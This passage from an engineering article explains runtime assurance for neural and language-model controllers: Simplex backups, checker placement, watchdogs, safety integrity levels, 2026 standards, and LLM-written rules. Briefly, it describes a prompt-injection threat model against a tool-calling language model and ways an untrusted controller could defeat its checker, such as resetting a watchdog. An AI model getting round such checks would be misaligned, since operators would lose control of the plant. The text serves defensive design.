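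The network can also learn while the backup is in control. In the Neural Simplex Architecture, software keeps computing the network's next command, simulates one step of it, and penalises the network if the backup could not have recovered from the result. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 rover trips. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a backup from 1,000 starting points. It gave an unrecoverable command in 100 trips before this retraining and in eight afterwards, and the number of trips that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the network may partly have learned this particular course, and the eight remaining failures are still a good reason to keep the backup.

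A separate comparison is relevant to the earlier question of whether to penalise a network when a checker overrules it. It used two learning algorithms to train networks to balance a simulated pendulum. Networks that learned only from the backup's replacement commands gave an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs, while those penalised for their own unrecoverable commands gave none. This favours penalties much more clearly than the shield experiments did, though again on one small task. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) nevertheless prefers retraining on the backup's actions during operation, because this requires no simulation.

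### When nobody has verified the backup either

Verifying a backup is hard for plants with complicated physics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for it by checking the backup's plans instead of the backup. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The network proposes the next command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with this command and then brings the plant to safety.
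3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan keeps the plant within its limits for ever, it replaces the stored plan. If not, or if the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan.

Each new plan starts with the network's own command, so the network is in control whenever a new plan passes. When a plan fails, the plant follows the last one that passed. The predictive safety filter also falls back on an old plan, but it needs an optimiser to produce its plans, while here any program can produce them, including another neural network. The system needs one safe plan to start with. After that, safety depends on the decision module and its model of the plant, however bad the two controllers are.

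Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on 12 simulated robots that had to cross a circle at the same time. The decision module rejected ten plans, and every robot still arrived. The closest pair came within 1.724 units of each other, just above the minimum of 1.7.

For simulated F-16s, the backup was a set of neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart, which the researchers applied to larger groups. With three aircraft and only these networks in control, two aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other; anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. When the decision module enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours that kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while adding the decision module let them fly much closer to their intended routes. Fifteen aircraft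 flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed, and came no closer than 1,500.5 feet to each other.

Half a foot is a comfortable margin only in a simulation where the aircraft obey the same equations as the decision module's forecast. Computing time is also a concern. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If a single processor simulated all 15 in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions. Late answers wouldn't cause a collision, because the stored plan continues, but the network would rarely be in control.

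### Last-moment takeover in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which rescued the unconscious student pilot over Arizona, has the same structure as Simplex but guards a human pilot instead of a neural network. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and climbs at five times the force of gravity. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the system compares the aircraft's predicted trajectory with a stored terrain map and starts the recovery when the trajectory touches the terrain. Control returns to the pilot after the recovery.

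Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in a US Air Force magazine, lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. A system that kept pulling them away from it would be dangerous in combat, and pilots would switch it off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks avoiding nuisance takeovers above recovering the aircraft. To avoid interfering, the system takes over only at the last moment, which leaves little room for error in the map or the predicted path.

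The system is meant to stop aircraft from flying into the ground while under control. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* counts 34 such accidents involving US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Shapiro reports that in tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. Even if those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.2 per cent.

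The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped to develop the system, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives a total of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Both are undated running totals, so the difference is probably one more rescue. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes of this type. The aircraft still fly with it, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes work to expand and upgrade it.

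The available figure for unwanted interventions is unofficial. A member of a test squadron told Fighter Sweep, a website about military aviation, that the squadron had three unwanted interventions in 1,000 flying hours. If that rate were typical, a pilot who flew 200 hours a year would experience one about every 20 months.

This record is good evidence that a simple automatic backup can take over from a capable controller at the last moment, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks. Pilots seldom fly towards the ground by mistake, whereas a network that had learned to save fuel by flying low might trigger the recovery every few minutes. Even a small chance of failure per recovery would then add up quickly. F-16 pilots can also override the system, so its symbolic rule doesn't have the final say over them.

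### What the aviation standard requires

The standards body ASTM publishes a standard for this kind of design, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269. It mainly concerns drones, and ASTM lists the 2021 edition as the active one. A "complex function", such as a neural network, does the normal work. Around it, the designer must build four trustworthy components: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. The main obligations are to:

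- develop the four components to the level of assurance that a safety assessment demands;
- measure the effect of every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery;
- make sure that changing controllers does not jolt the aircraft dangerously;
- have exactly one source of commands at all times, which only the safety monitor selects;
- give the recovery function only checked data, and have its output ready the moment the monitor selects it;
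- detect and handle failures of the protective components themselves.

The designer must also work out where the protection applies. If $D_{M_j}$ is the set of conditions in which monitor $j$ reliably detects misbehaviour, and $D_{RF_i}$ the set in which recovery function $i$ works, the protection covers

$$D = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

and the system may operate only there. For example, a drone's monitor might work everywhere, but its only recovery function, an emergency landing, might work only over open fields. The drone then has to stay away from the city, or the designer has to add another recovery function.

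Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the group that revised the standard, write in their paper *ASTM F3269* that the protective components need the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed without protection. The designer avoids verifying the network to that level but has to verify those components to it.

The standard is less strict about usefulness. It only recommends that designers prevent chattering and keep false alarms to a rate they consider acceptable. It also advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

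The appendices include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural-network flight controller. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the first edition of the standard to learned components in aircraft. It accepts that such a component "may still contain surprises" and relies on the architecture to keep them from affecting safety.

### Plants that cannot simply stop

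After a fault, a fail-safe system stops its task and moves to a safe condition, as when a rover brakes. A fail-operational system has to keep performing its essential task because stopping would cause harm. ASTM allows for both, and calls the second kind of recovery "fail functional".

The simulated F-16s started with a plan to circle forever, which Mehmood and colleagues suggest as a way to give people time to intervene. The plan is "permanently safe" only because the simulation doesn't include fuel. A real aircraft, which will run out of fuel, needs a chain of backups: one to circle, another to fly to a runway and perhaps a third to land in a field. The ASTM standard requires a priority scheme for choosing among recovery functions when several are available.

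Medical devices can be harder still to back up. The artificial pancreas should keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre, but it can't remove insulin it has already delivered. Its backup can only switch off the pump, so the decision module has to anticipate low glucose early. Phan and colleagues define a state as recoverable if switching off the pump prevents glucose from falling below the lower limit. The definition doesn't include the upper limit, although glucose rises when a patient with type 1 diabetes goes without insulin. Their backup therefore protects against low glucose but contributes to high glucose if it stays in control for long. In the tests, retraining made the backup unnecessary after the first 400 of 10,000 simulated runs, but a patient whose body changed could need it for hours.

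When an electricity grid is heavily loaded, disconnecting an overloaded line pushes its current onto neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. Shutting down the whole grid would protect the equipment but cut power to hospitals. A useful backup controller has to keep supply and demand balanced, for instance by disconnecting customers in an order engineers agreed in advance. It may have to do this for hours, so its reliability matters much more than that of a backup that only has to apply the brakes.

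A backup can also satisfy every written constraint and still be of little use. The rover's backup brakes, turns to a random safe heading and drives on slowly. In the 456 trips where it took over, it was in control for an average of 156 steps, longer than the average whole trip when the network was tested alone (about 139 steps). The tank's backup closes the inlet and switches off the heater, so nobody gets hot water until the network returns. This hardly matters once a year, but if it happens every morning, someone will probably disconnect the decision module. As with a shield, engineers should track how often the backup intervenes and how long it stays in control.

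### A person as the fallback

The ASTM standard allows a person to be either the complex function or the recovery function. In its example of ground-collision avoidance, the pilot is the untrusted component because even a licensed pilot may be disoriented or unconscious.

Warning a person is often not enough, as the F-16 shows. Pilots ignored or switched off its six earlier warning systems, and the accident rate did not change, according to Air Force Magazine. The military doctor Pete Mapes reviewed the accident data in 2003 and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because the pilot was incapacitated or could not react in time. A person can also interfere with a working backup. In tests of the automatic system, an aircraft lost hundreds of feet of altitude because the pilot overrode the system for 0.3 seconds, according to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR.

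Whether a person can serve as the fallback depends largely on how much time they have to act. In the tank with the slow valve, someone has to start closing the inlet by the time the tank holds 96 litres. An operator who needs a minute to notice an alarm, understand it and act must therefore hear it at 66 litres. But the tank passes 66 litres on every normal fill, so the operator would soon learn to ignore the alarm. A later alarm would be more informative but would leave too little time to respond.

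People can help much more once an automatic backup has brought the plant to a state that can last. With the inlet closed, an operator has several minutes to find out whether the sensor or the network was at fault, and can decide whether to restart the network, run the tank by hand or call an engineer. When an aircraft is circling in a holding pattern, a remote pilot can choose a runway, as long as the radio link works and the fuel lasts.

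## Making the check unavoidable and fast enough

All the guarantees described so far assume that every command passes through the checker and that the checker answers in time. Computer security had to solve the first of these problems for access to files. In 1972 a planning study for the US Air Force described a component that it called a reference monitor, which has to meet three conditions. They carry over to a plant almost unchanged:

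1. Every command to the equipment passes through the checker.
2. The proposer cannot alter the checker, its rules or its readings.
3. The checker is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The last condition is harder to meet with a more sophisticated checker. A physics simulator catches dangers that a rule table misses, but it may have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, any of which could be wrong. One solution is to have the large program find a plan and a small one verify it. For the tank, a planner could submit a sequence of valve settings and predicted levels, and a page of code could check that each level follows from the previous one and stays below 100 litres.

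*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker of this kind for office software in which a language model calls tools such as databases and email. The design assumes that an attacker may already control the model, for example through instructions hidden in a document. Before the work starts, a member of staff signs a list of steps. Each step contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the next, so any change to the steps or their order is detectable. A symbolic controller releases one step at a time and allows a tool call only if its details match that step. In the paper's tests, this cut the success rate of attacks to nearly zero.

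A plant needs more than a valid signature, though. The signature proves that someone authorised opening the inlet, but the tank may have filled up since.

### Four places to put the checker

How well a checker meets the first two conditions depends mostly on where it runs.

| Placement | What protects the checker | A single failure that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| In the proposer's own program | Only the correctness of that program | A memory error overwrites the 100-litre limit |
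| In a separate process on the same computer | The operating system, which keeps the two programs' memory apart | An attacker gains control of the operating system |
| On a separate controller | Its own processor, and wiring that connects the valve to nothing else | The controller's output sticks at "open" |
| In a hardwired safety system | Its own sensor, wiring and shut-off valve | The shut-off valve jams open |

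A checker inside the proposer's program is easy to build and catches ordinary mistakes by the network. But commands then pass through the checker only by programming convention, and one forgotten line that writes directly to the valve bypasses the checker. If the checker runs as a separate process, the operating system can give it alone permission to use the valve. The two programs still share a processor, so a network that takes up all the computing time can make the checker late without touching its memory.

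A separate controller, usually a programmable logic controller, removes that problem. It can still run fairly complicated rules, such as a shield's lookup table. The weak point is often the engineering laptop used to load the checking program, because anyone who controls the laptop can replace that program.

In the hardwired version, a float switch at 90 litres cuts the power to a second inlet valve, which a spring then closes. The valve also closes in a power cut. This design has no program to alter and almost nothing to analyse. With another shut-off valve in series, one jammed valve no longer defeats the system. However, a float switch can't enforce a rule about the order of commands or calculate how much heater power is acceptable at 80 °C. It therefore makes sense to run a detailed checker on a separate controller and back it up with a few crude limits in hardware.

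This separation does not help if both layers read the same faulty level sensor. The float switch is valuable partly because it provides a second measurement of the level by a very different method.

### How old the facts are

A checker evaluates a command using sensor readings that are out of date by the time the command takes effect. Suppose the tank's level reading is up to 0.5 seconds old when it reaches the network. The network takes 0.3 seconds to propose a command, the checker takes 0.1, and the message to the valve takes another 0.1. The reading may therefore be a second old when the valve starts to move. If two litres a second are flowing in, the tank may hold two litres more than the level used in the check.

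The checker can reduce the gap by taking its own reading after the network finishes, which cuts the reading's maximum age to 0.7 seconds. It then has to allow for the remaining 1.4 litres, either by predicting what the level will be when the command takes effect or by tightening the limit.

Delays can also be irregular. A command to open the inlet may be safe when the tank holds 70 litres, but if a congested network delays it by ten seconds, it arrives when the tank holds 90. Each approval should therefore have an expiry time, and the device at the valve should discard any command that arrives later.

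Engineers also need to know the checker's worst-case execution time, the longest it could ever take, because a checker that is fast on average can still miss deadlines. The drone filter of Tscholl and colleagues was nearly always on time, yet it missed a deadline about every 25 seconds.

Timing many runs of the check gives only a lower bound on its worst-case running time. To get an upper bound, engineers analyse every path through the program, using a fixed limit on each loop and a timing model of the processor. This is practical for a rule table, which always makes the same few comparisons. A general constraint solver may need milliseconds for one problem and hours for a similar one, so the only useful bound is a time limit that stops it.

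### How long the plant allows

The available time depends on the plant. The process safety time is how long a fault in the process or its controls takes to cause an accident if nothing intervenes. For the tank, it varies widely with the fault. If the controller wrongly leaves the inlet open at 60 litres, the tank overflows in 20 seconds. If it wrongly leaves a 6-kilowatt heater on when those 60 litres are at 80 °C, the water takes about seven minutes to reach 90 °C.

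Detecting the fault, deciding what to do and moving the valve must all fit within this time. Many engineers try to use no more than half of it, which is ten seconds for the inlet. If the safety valve takes three seconds to close, seven remain for the sensor and the checker. A constraint solver used there would need a time limit, but for the heater a minute of computing would do no harm.

### When the checker itself is late

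If the checker has not returned a result by its deadline, the system must treat the command as rejected. A crashed checker can't send a rejection, so the part of the system nearest the actuator has to act when it receives no message. Engineers use a watchdog for this, a timer that the checker must keep resetting. For the tank, the valve's output circuit could hold the inlet open only while a fresh approval arrives every second. If the approvals stop for any reason, the circuit cuts the power and the spring closes the valve.

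A common mistake is to keep the last command in force because changing nothing seems cautious. If that command was "open", the tank keeps filling. Holding the last command is acceptable only if the plant can stay safe under it until someone intervenes. Where stopping is dangerous, as in an aircraft, the output stage can follow a stored plan that the checker approved earlier.

The network's program must also have no access to the watchdog. If it can reset the timer, it may keep doing so after the checker has crashed.

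### Why slow language models stay in an outer loop

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control, put the response time of such models at seconds to minutes and the cycle time of the fast control loop at milliseconds. These are orders of magnitude rather than measurements, but the 34 seconds per decision in the heater experiment of Vyas and Mercangöz falls within the range. The usual solution is to have the language model adjust the settings of an ordinary controller, which does the fast work. In slightly simplified notation, the command at time $t$ is

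$$u(t) = K\big(s(t), \theta_k\big) \quad \text{for } t_k \le t < t_{k+1}$$

where $K$ is the ordinary controller, $s(t)$ is the current state, and $\theta_k$ is the latest group of settings from the model, which arrived at time $t_k$. The settings might include a target temperature. The controller $K$ responds to the plant as it is now, but $\theta_k$ rests on data from time $t_k - \tau$, where $\tau$ is the time the model took to answer.

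Suppose new settings arrive once a minute and each answer takes 30 seconds. Just before an update, the settings in use are based on data that are 90 seconds old. In that time the heater can warm 60 litres by about 2 °C, which hardly affects the choice of a target temperature, but the inlet can deliver 180 litres, nearly twice what the tank holds. A language model this slow can sensibly set the target temperature, but it is too slow to control when the inlet closes.

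Du and Chan point out that control engineers already have mathematics for most of these problems, because they have long run controllers over unreliable networks. A slow answer acts like a transmission delay, and a call that times out acts like a lost message, leaving the previous settings in force. Keeping those settings is reasonable here because the fast controller and the checker are still working and an old target temperature is not dangerous in itself.

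A wrong answer is harder to deal with, because it arrives on time and looks normal. Du and Chan treat it as a disturbance. If the inner loop tolerates disturbances and the model's error has a known bound, the plant's deviation from its intended behaviour is bounded too. They call this a template for proofs rather than a theorem. The second condition is hard to meet, because nobody can yet give a general bound on a language model's errors, but a symbolic limit can impose a bound from outside the model. If the checker accepts only targets between 40 and 80 °C, no accepted target can be more than 40 degrees from a correct target in that range. The water may still be cooler than it should be, but the temperature limit doesn't depend on the model.

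Even if every setting stays within its limits, a model could make a plant unstable by switching it back and forth between two acceptable modes. Du and Chan found that researchers have hardly analysed this problem. A minimum time between changes would be a simple precaution.

Du and Chan's survey compares three systems and concludes that guarantees weaken as the model moves closer to the fast control loop. With LLM4PLC, a language model writes a controller's program in advance, and engineers can verify the program before using it. SayCan chooses a robot's next task every few seconds, subject to checks while the robot runs. RT-2 outputs a robot's movements directly, in under a second, with essentially no formal guarantee.

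Three examples are too few to establish a general rule, and the pattern seems to reflect the lack of a filter as much as the model's position. The safety filters for drones and robot arms already check commands from networks that issue many of them a second. Du and Chan say that keeping language models in the outer loop reflects what researchers can currently prove, and that a fast enough model could work in the inner loop if a certified filter still had the final say.

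### Safety instrumented systems

In process plants, the hardwired float switch and its valve would count as a simple safety instrumented system. Such a system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and its only function is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. It is independent of the ordinary control system and overrules it. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries.

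The standards grade each safety function, such as "close the shut-off valve at 90 litres", by its safety integrity level (SIL). The level is based on the average probability that the function fails when called on if the plant needs it no more than once a year, or on its rate of dangerous failures per hour if the plant needs it more often.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
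|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-9}$ |

Suppose the tank's float switch and shut-off valve together suffer two dangerous failures per million hours, and nobody notices a failure until the yearly test. On average, a failure then goes unnoticed for half a year, so the probability of failure on demand is about

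$$\frac{\lambda T}{2} = \frac{2 \times 10^{-6} \times 8{,}760}{2} \approx 0.0088$$

where $\lambda$ is the failure rate and $T$ the number of hours between tests. This falls in the band for SIL 2. If the ordinary controls let the level reach 90 litres once every two years, the expected number of overflows is 0.5 × 0.0088 = 0.0044 a year, or one in about 230 years.

Suppose a neural network replaces the ordinary controller and pushes the level up to the float switch every day. The hourly measure then applies, and two failures per million hours is only SIL 1. Almost any dangerous failure now leads to an overflow within a day, long before the yearly test could find it. Expected overflows rise to about 0.0175 a year, or one in 57 years. The safety system is physically the same, but it protects the tank only a quarter as well because it is needed so often. This is another reason to track how often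 a checker intervenes.

These figures cover hardware that wears out or breaks at random. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, distinguishes these random failures from systematic ones, which have a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures. If an engineer mounts the float switch at 105 litres by mistake, it and every identical copy will fail on every demand, even though the calculated probability of failure is still 0.0088.

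For this reason, a calculated failure rate isn't enough to claim a SIL. The standards also require reviews, tests and controlled changes throughout development, with stricter requirements at higher levels. These measures make a wrong rule less likely, but no one can convert them into a probability that the rule is right.

### Standards, guidance and law in 2026

Official texts mostly support keeping the safety function separate from the network, though few directly address neural networks that propose actions. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies, covers AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment. It warns that, because AI can be unreliable and invent plausible falsehoods, systems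 such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

That wording does not rule out a language model that proposes commands for a separate checker to approve or reject. The guidance still advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, to set thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation, and to make sure the plant can make that switch. A person can approve a new target temperature, but not every valve command when an overflow is 20 seconds away, so fast decisions still need an automatic check.

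CISA also prefers designs in which the control network sends data out and the AI system has no permanent connection into it. A neural proposer needs some inbound connection, so the closest match to this advice is a narrow one that can carry only proposals to the checker. The guidance is voluntary, and CISA notes that existing technical standards for AI mainly address office and business systems.

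ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI by how it affects a safety function and by whether engineers have methods to show that it is safe enough. For AI that lacks such methods, which may include deep neural networks, the report identifies no adequate approach if the AI has even an indirect effect on safety. Its examples of an indirect effect include changing how often a safety system has to act, as the network does when it fills the tank to the float switch every day. The report accepts such AI only if segregation and control of its behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function. It also allows AI to keep learning during operation only in this category.

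A safety system therefore does not by itself make a neural proposer acceptable. Engineers could strengthen their case by designing the safety system for constant demands, so that the network cannot exceed the assumed demand rate. The Bureau of Indian Standards text also describes a conventional supervision function that keeps an AI controller within safe limits, and warns that very tight limits leave the AI with nothing useful to do.

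The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series will set requirements, unlike the technical report it succeeds, which only informs. DIN, the German standards body, lists conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI among the subjects of Part 1 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. The series was still in preparation in spring 2026, when comments closed on Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, which gives examples of application.

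In the European Union, the AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in certain regulated products. The duties of its developers include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it should exclude a plain interlock. The neural network whose outputs the interlock checks may still be covered, depending on the network's intended purpose and what happens if it fails.

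The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, comes closer to symbolic primacy. Under it, control systems whose behaviour changes as they learn must never make a machine act outside its defined task and range of movement, and an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning in this way. The regulation doesn't specify how a manufacturer must enforce the limit, but a checker on a separate controller would be an obvious way.

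## Whether the rules and the plant model are right

A checker with its own processor, fresh readings and a watchdog still relies on the rules and plant model that engineers have given it. Even if it applies them without error, it can permit harm when the rules omit or misstate a hazard, or when the plant behaves differently from the model.

Suppose the rules forbid heating the tank when it is empty, and the engineers defined "empty" as zero litres, but it takes 15 litres of water to cover the heating element. If the tank holds 5 litres and the network proposes full power, every rule permits it and the exposed element burns out.

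Replacing the heater in the 12-litre tank can make the safety filter's model wrong. In the model, each kilowatt warms the water by 0.02 °C a second. Suppose a technician fits a heater that gives out 25 per cent more heat than its label states. The filter still allows $44 - 0.45T$ kilowatts, so the water settles at about 91.4 °C instead of 90 °C. At that temperature, the model predicts that the filter's command will cool the water, but the actual temperature stays constant.

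### Rules that people switch off

Engineers who fear missing a hazard can tighten every limit, but the system may then fail to do its job. If they add a generous margin for the sensor, another for the valve and a third as a precaution, the tank may stop filling at 60 litres and run out of hot water every morning. As with a backup controller that takes over too often, someone will probably disconnect the checker, which removes the 90 °C limit along with the overcautious level limit.

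If a rule stops the tank once a day and a real danger arises once in ten years, about 3,650 stops are false for each one that is needed. An operator who has seen a few hundred false stops has good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, its chief electronics technician, testified that managers had stopped the general alarm from sounding automatically because they didn't want false alarms to wake people at night. Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that the setting was deliberate and followed normal maritime practice. The rig's alarm only made a noise, as did the early warning systems that F-16 pilots ignored. People have more to gain from bypassing an interlock, because it stops the work.

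Some bypasses are legitimate, for instance during maintenance. It helps if an operator can suspend one rule instead of the whole checker, and if the suspension is logged and expires after a few hours. Engineers can also find the rules that block the most commands and check whether any of those commands would have done harm.

### Where the rules come from

Engineers usually begin with a hazard analysis. In one common method, the hazard and operability study, a team goes through the plant part by part and combines each quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For the tank, "less level" prompts the team to ask what happens when the water no longer covers the heating element. The method depends on someone on the team knowing that the element has to stay covered.

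Existing plants also have interlock lists, which often contain lessons from past accidents. But these lists were written for human operators, so they leave out things that no operator would do. A list might not forbid leaving the inlet and the drain open together all night. A network rewarded for a steady temperature could learn to do this, because running cold water through the tank keeps the temperature very steady.

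Software can also mine rules from operating records by looking for conditions that have always held. Such rules describe what the plant has done, which may be narrower than what is safe. Suppose a program sets a limit at the highest value of some reading in 1,000 fills. By the ranking argument behind prediction sets, the next fill has a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding that limit even if nothing has changed. With 200 such limits, there will be an average of about one false alarm every five fills. The records also contain little about accidents that haven't happened, so people still have to review the mined rules and add the missing ones.

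### How often a language model gets a rule right

Many requirements already exist as sentences in manuals, and a language model can translate them into logic. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) tested seven models on 500 requirements that experts had written for driver assistance, drones, automated guided vehicles and smart homes. The models had to translate each requirement into signal temporal logic, a temporal logic with measured quantities and clock times. The two best models translated 89.0 and 88.6 per cent correctly in one pass.

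In one example, a user asked for a projector room's blind to "remain closed for the next 5 minutes". A small model wrote

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,300]}\,\text{closed} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \mathbf{G}_{[0,300]}\,\text{closed}$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point" and $\mathbf{G}$ "throughout", and the subscript gives the interval in seconds. A blind that closed for one second would satisfy the first formula.

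Ye and Yin address this by translating each formula back into plain language and showing it to the user, who accepts it or explains what is wrong without having to read the logic. With up to ten rounds of this, the two best models each reached 99.2 per cent, but one of them stayed at about 90 per cent when it was told only that the formula was wrong and to try again.

Weaker models improved less reliably. One improved from 17.6 to 48.0 per cent, but on a requirement with four linked conditions it fixed the first condition and then returned the same incomplete formula in every remaining round. The smallest model improved only from 6.8 to 7.8 per cent.

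The 99.2 per cent is the share of formulas accepted by another language model, which played the user. Experts who audited 634 accepted formulas found five wrong, so the share that were correct is probably a little lower. Real people accepted a formula in 202 of 280 other sessions, and in at least 92.5 per cent of sessions with the four strongest models. A user's acceptance is weaker evidence than an expert's audit, because a user can overlook the same detail in the original sentence and in the read-back.

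A plant needs many rules, so even a low error rate of 0.8 per cent per rule matters. If the errors are independent, a set of 50 rules has a one in three chance of containing at least one wrong rule. At 11 per cent per rule, that chance rises to about 99.7 per cent.

Industrial requirements can be harder than these. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o, now an old model, translated 49 of them (44 per cent) into correct formulas on its own. It found 98.5 per cent of the basic facts needed, such as "GPS signal restored", but often connected them wrongly. Accuracy was 88.4 per cent when the model first broke each sentence into a tree and fixed rules then turned the tree into a formula.

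One of those requirements was that, in a certain mode, the navigation system "will be set" to one of four kinds of calculation. This was meant to allow a short delay, but GPT-4o's formula required the setting immediately, so a checker using it would reject correct behaviour. Translation errors can therefore make a rule too strict as well as too lax.

A model that writes rules may also copy a mistake from the system those rules are supposed to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a written requirement and a C program that might not meet it. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong, and a faithful specification should reject those. Some generated specifications accepted wrong programs, either because they were too weak to expose the bug or because they described what the program did instead of what it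 should do. More elaborate prompts did not fully fix this. If the tank's old control program mistakenly sets the limit at 110 litres, a model that reads the program while writing the rules may use the same limit.

Using separate models for translation and comparison reduces the risk of missing a mismatch between a requirement and its formal statement. In *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026), one model translates the formal statement back into English without seeing the original requirement, so it can't fill in what the author meant. A second model then compares the translation with the original requirement.

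### What a consistency check can find

Software can check a set of rules for some errors without any record of what the rules were meant to achieve. It can search for states in which two rules conflict and for rules that never apply. If it computes a safe set, as it does when building a shield, an empty set means that the rules cannot be kept in this model of the plant. Finding errors that leave the rules consistent takes a person or a second source of information about the plant.

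| Error | Tank example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "Heater off below 20 litres" and "heater on below 40 °C" | A solver, which returns 10 litres at 30 °C |
| Rule that never applies | "Close the inlet above 200 litres", in a tank that holds 110 to the brim | A solver with the plant model |
| Wrong operator | "Closed at some point" for "closed throughout" | A person who reads the rule in plain language |
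| Wrong number | A limit of 110 litres instead of 100 | A person who knows the tank, or its data sheet |
| Missing rule | Nothing about an uncovered heating element | A hazard analysis |

A formula can have correct syntax and still mean the wrong thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that language models write descriptions of planning problems with correct syntax more than 96 per cent of the time, but that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the descriptions had the correct meaning. The survey also notes that a program can check the meaning of a new rule only against a correct formal model of the domain, which is what the engineers are trying to write.

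Software can help a reviewer by listing concrete consequences of the rules. If it shows that the rules permit full power at 5 litres, the reviewer can judge whether that is acceptable rather than whether a formula is right. An engineer who never thought of the case may recognise the danger at once. The search still covers only quantities in the model, so if nobody modelled the water's pressure, no example will involve it.

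### When the plant departs from its model

Engineers have three main remedies for errors in the plant model, and each changes what the guarantee covers.

The filter can allow for an error in the plant model in advance, as it can for an unmodelled source of heat. If the heater in the 12-litre tank may be up to 30 per cent stronger than its label, the filter can use 0.026 °C a second per kilowatt instead of 0.02. It then allows at most 2.7 kilowatts at 90 °C instead of 3.5. The guarantee now holds for every heater within that range, including the one that is 25 per cent too strong, but not for one that is 40 per cent too strong. The drawback is that if the heater matches its label, the water never gets hotter than about 88 °C.

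The second remedy is monitoring. A program compares the model's predictions with the sensor measurements, and a backup takes over if they differ by too much. At 80 °C and 8 kilowatts, the model predicts a rise of 1.0 °C in ten seconds, but the stronger heater causes a rise of 1.4 °C. If each thermometer reading is accurate to 0.05 °C and the alarm threshold is 0.2 °C, the monitor will detect the difference.

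The monitor can still miss a true difference of up to 0.3 °C in ten seconds, or 0.03 °C a second, and with this filter a steady error of that size takes the water to 93 °C. Comparing over 100 seconds reduces the possible overshoot to 0.3 °C, but the alarm then comes much later. The system therefore needs both a margin that covers every error the monitor could miss and a monitor that detects larger errors while the backup can still work.

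A monitor also tests the model only under conditions the plant has been in. If the heater has never run above half power, the measurements provide little evidence about how it behaves at full power. The backup should not depend on the part of the model that has failed. Switching the heater off is a good backup here because it is safe no matter how strong the heater is.

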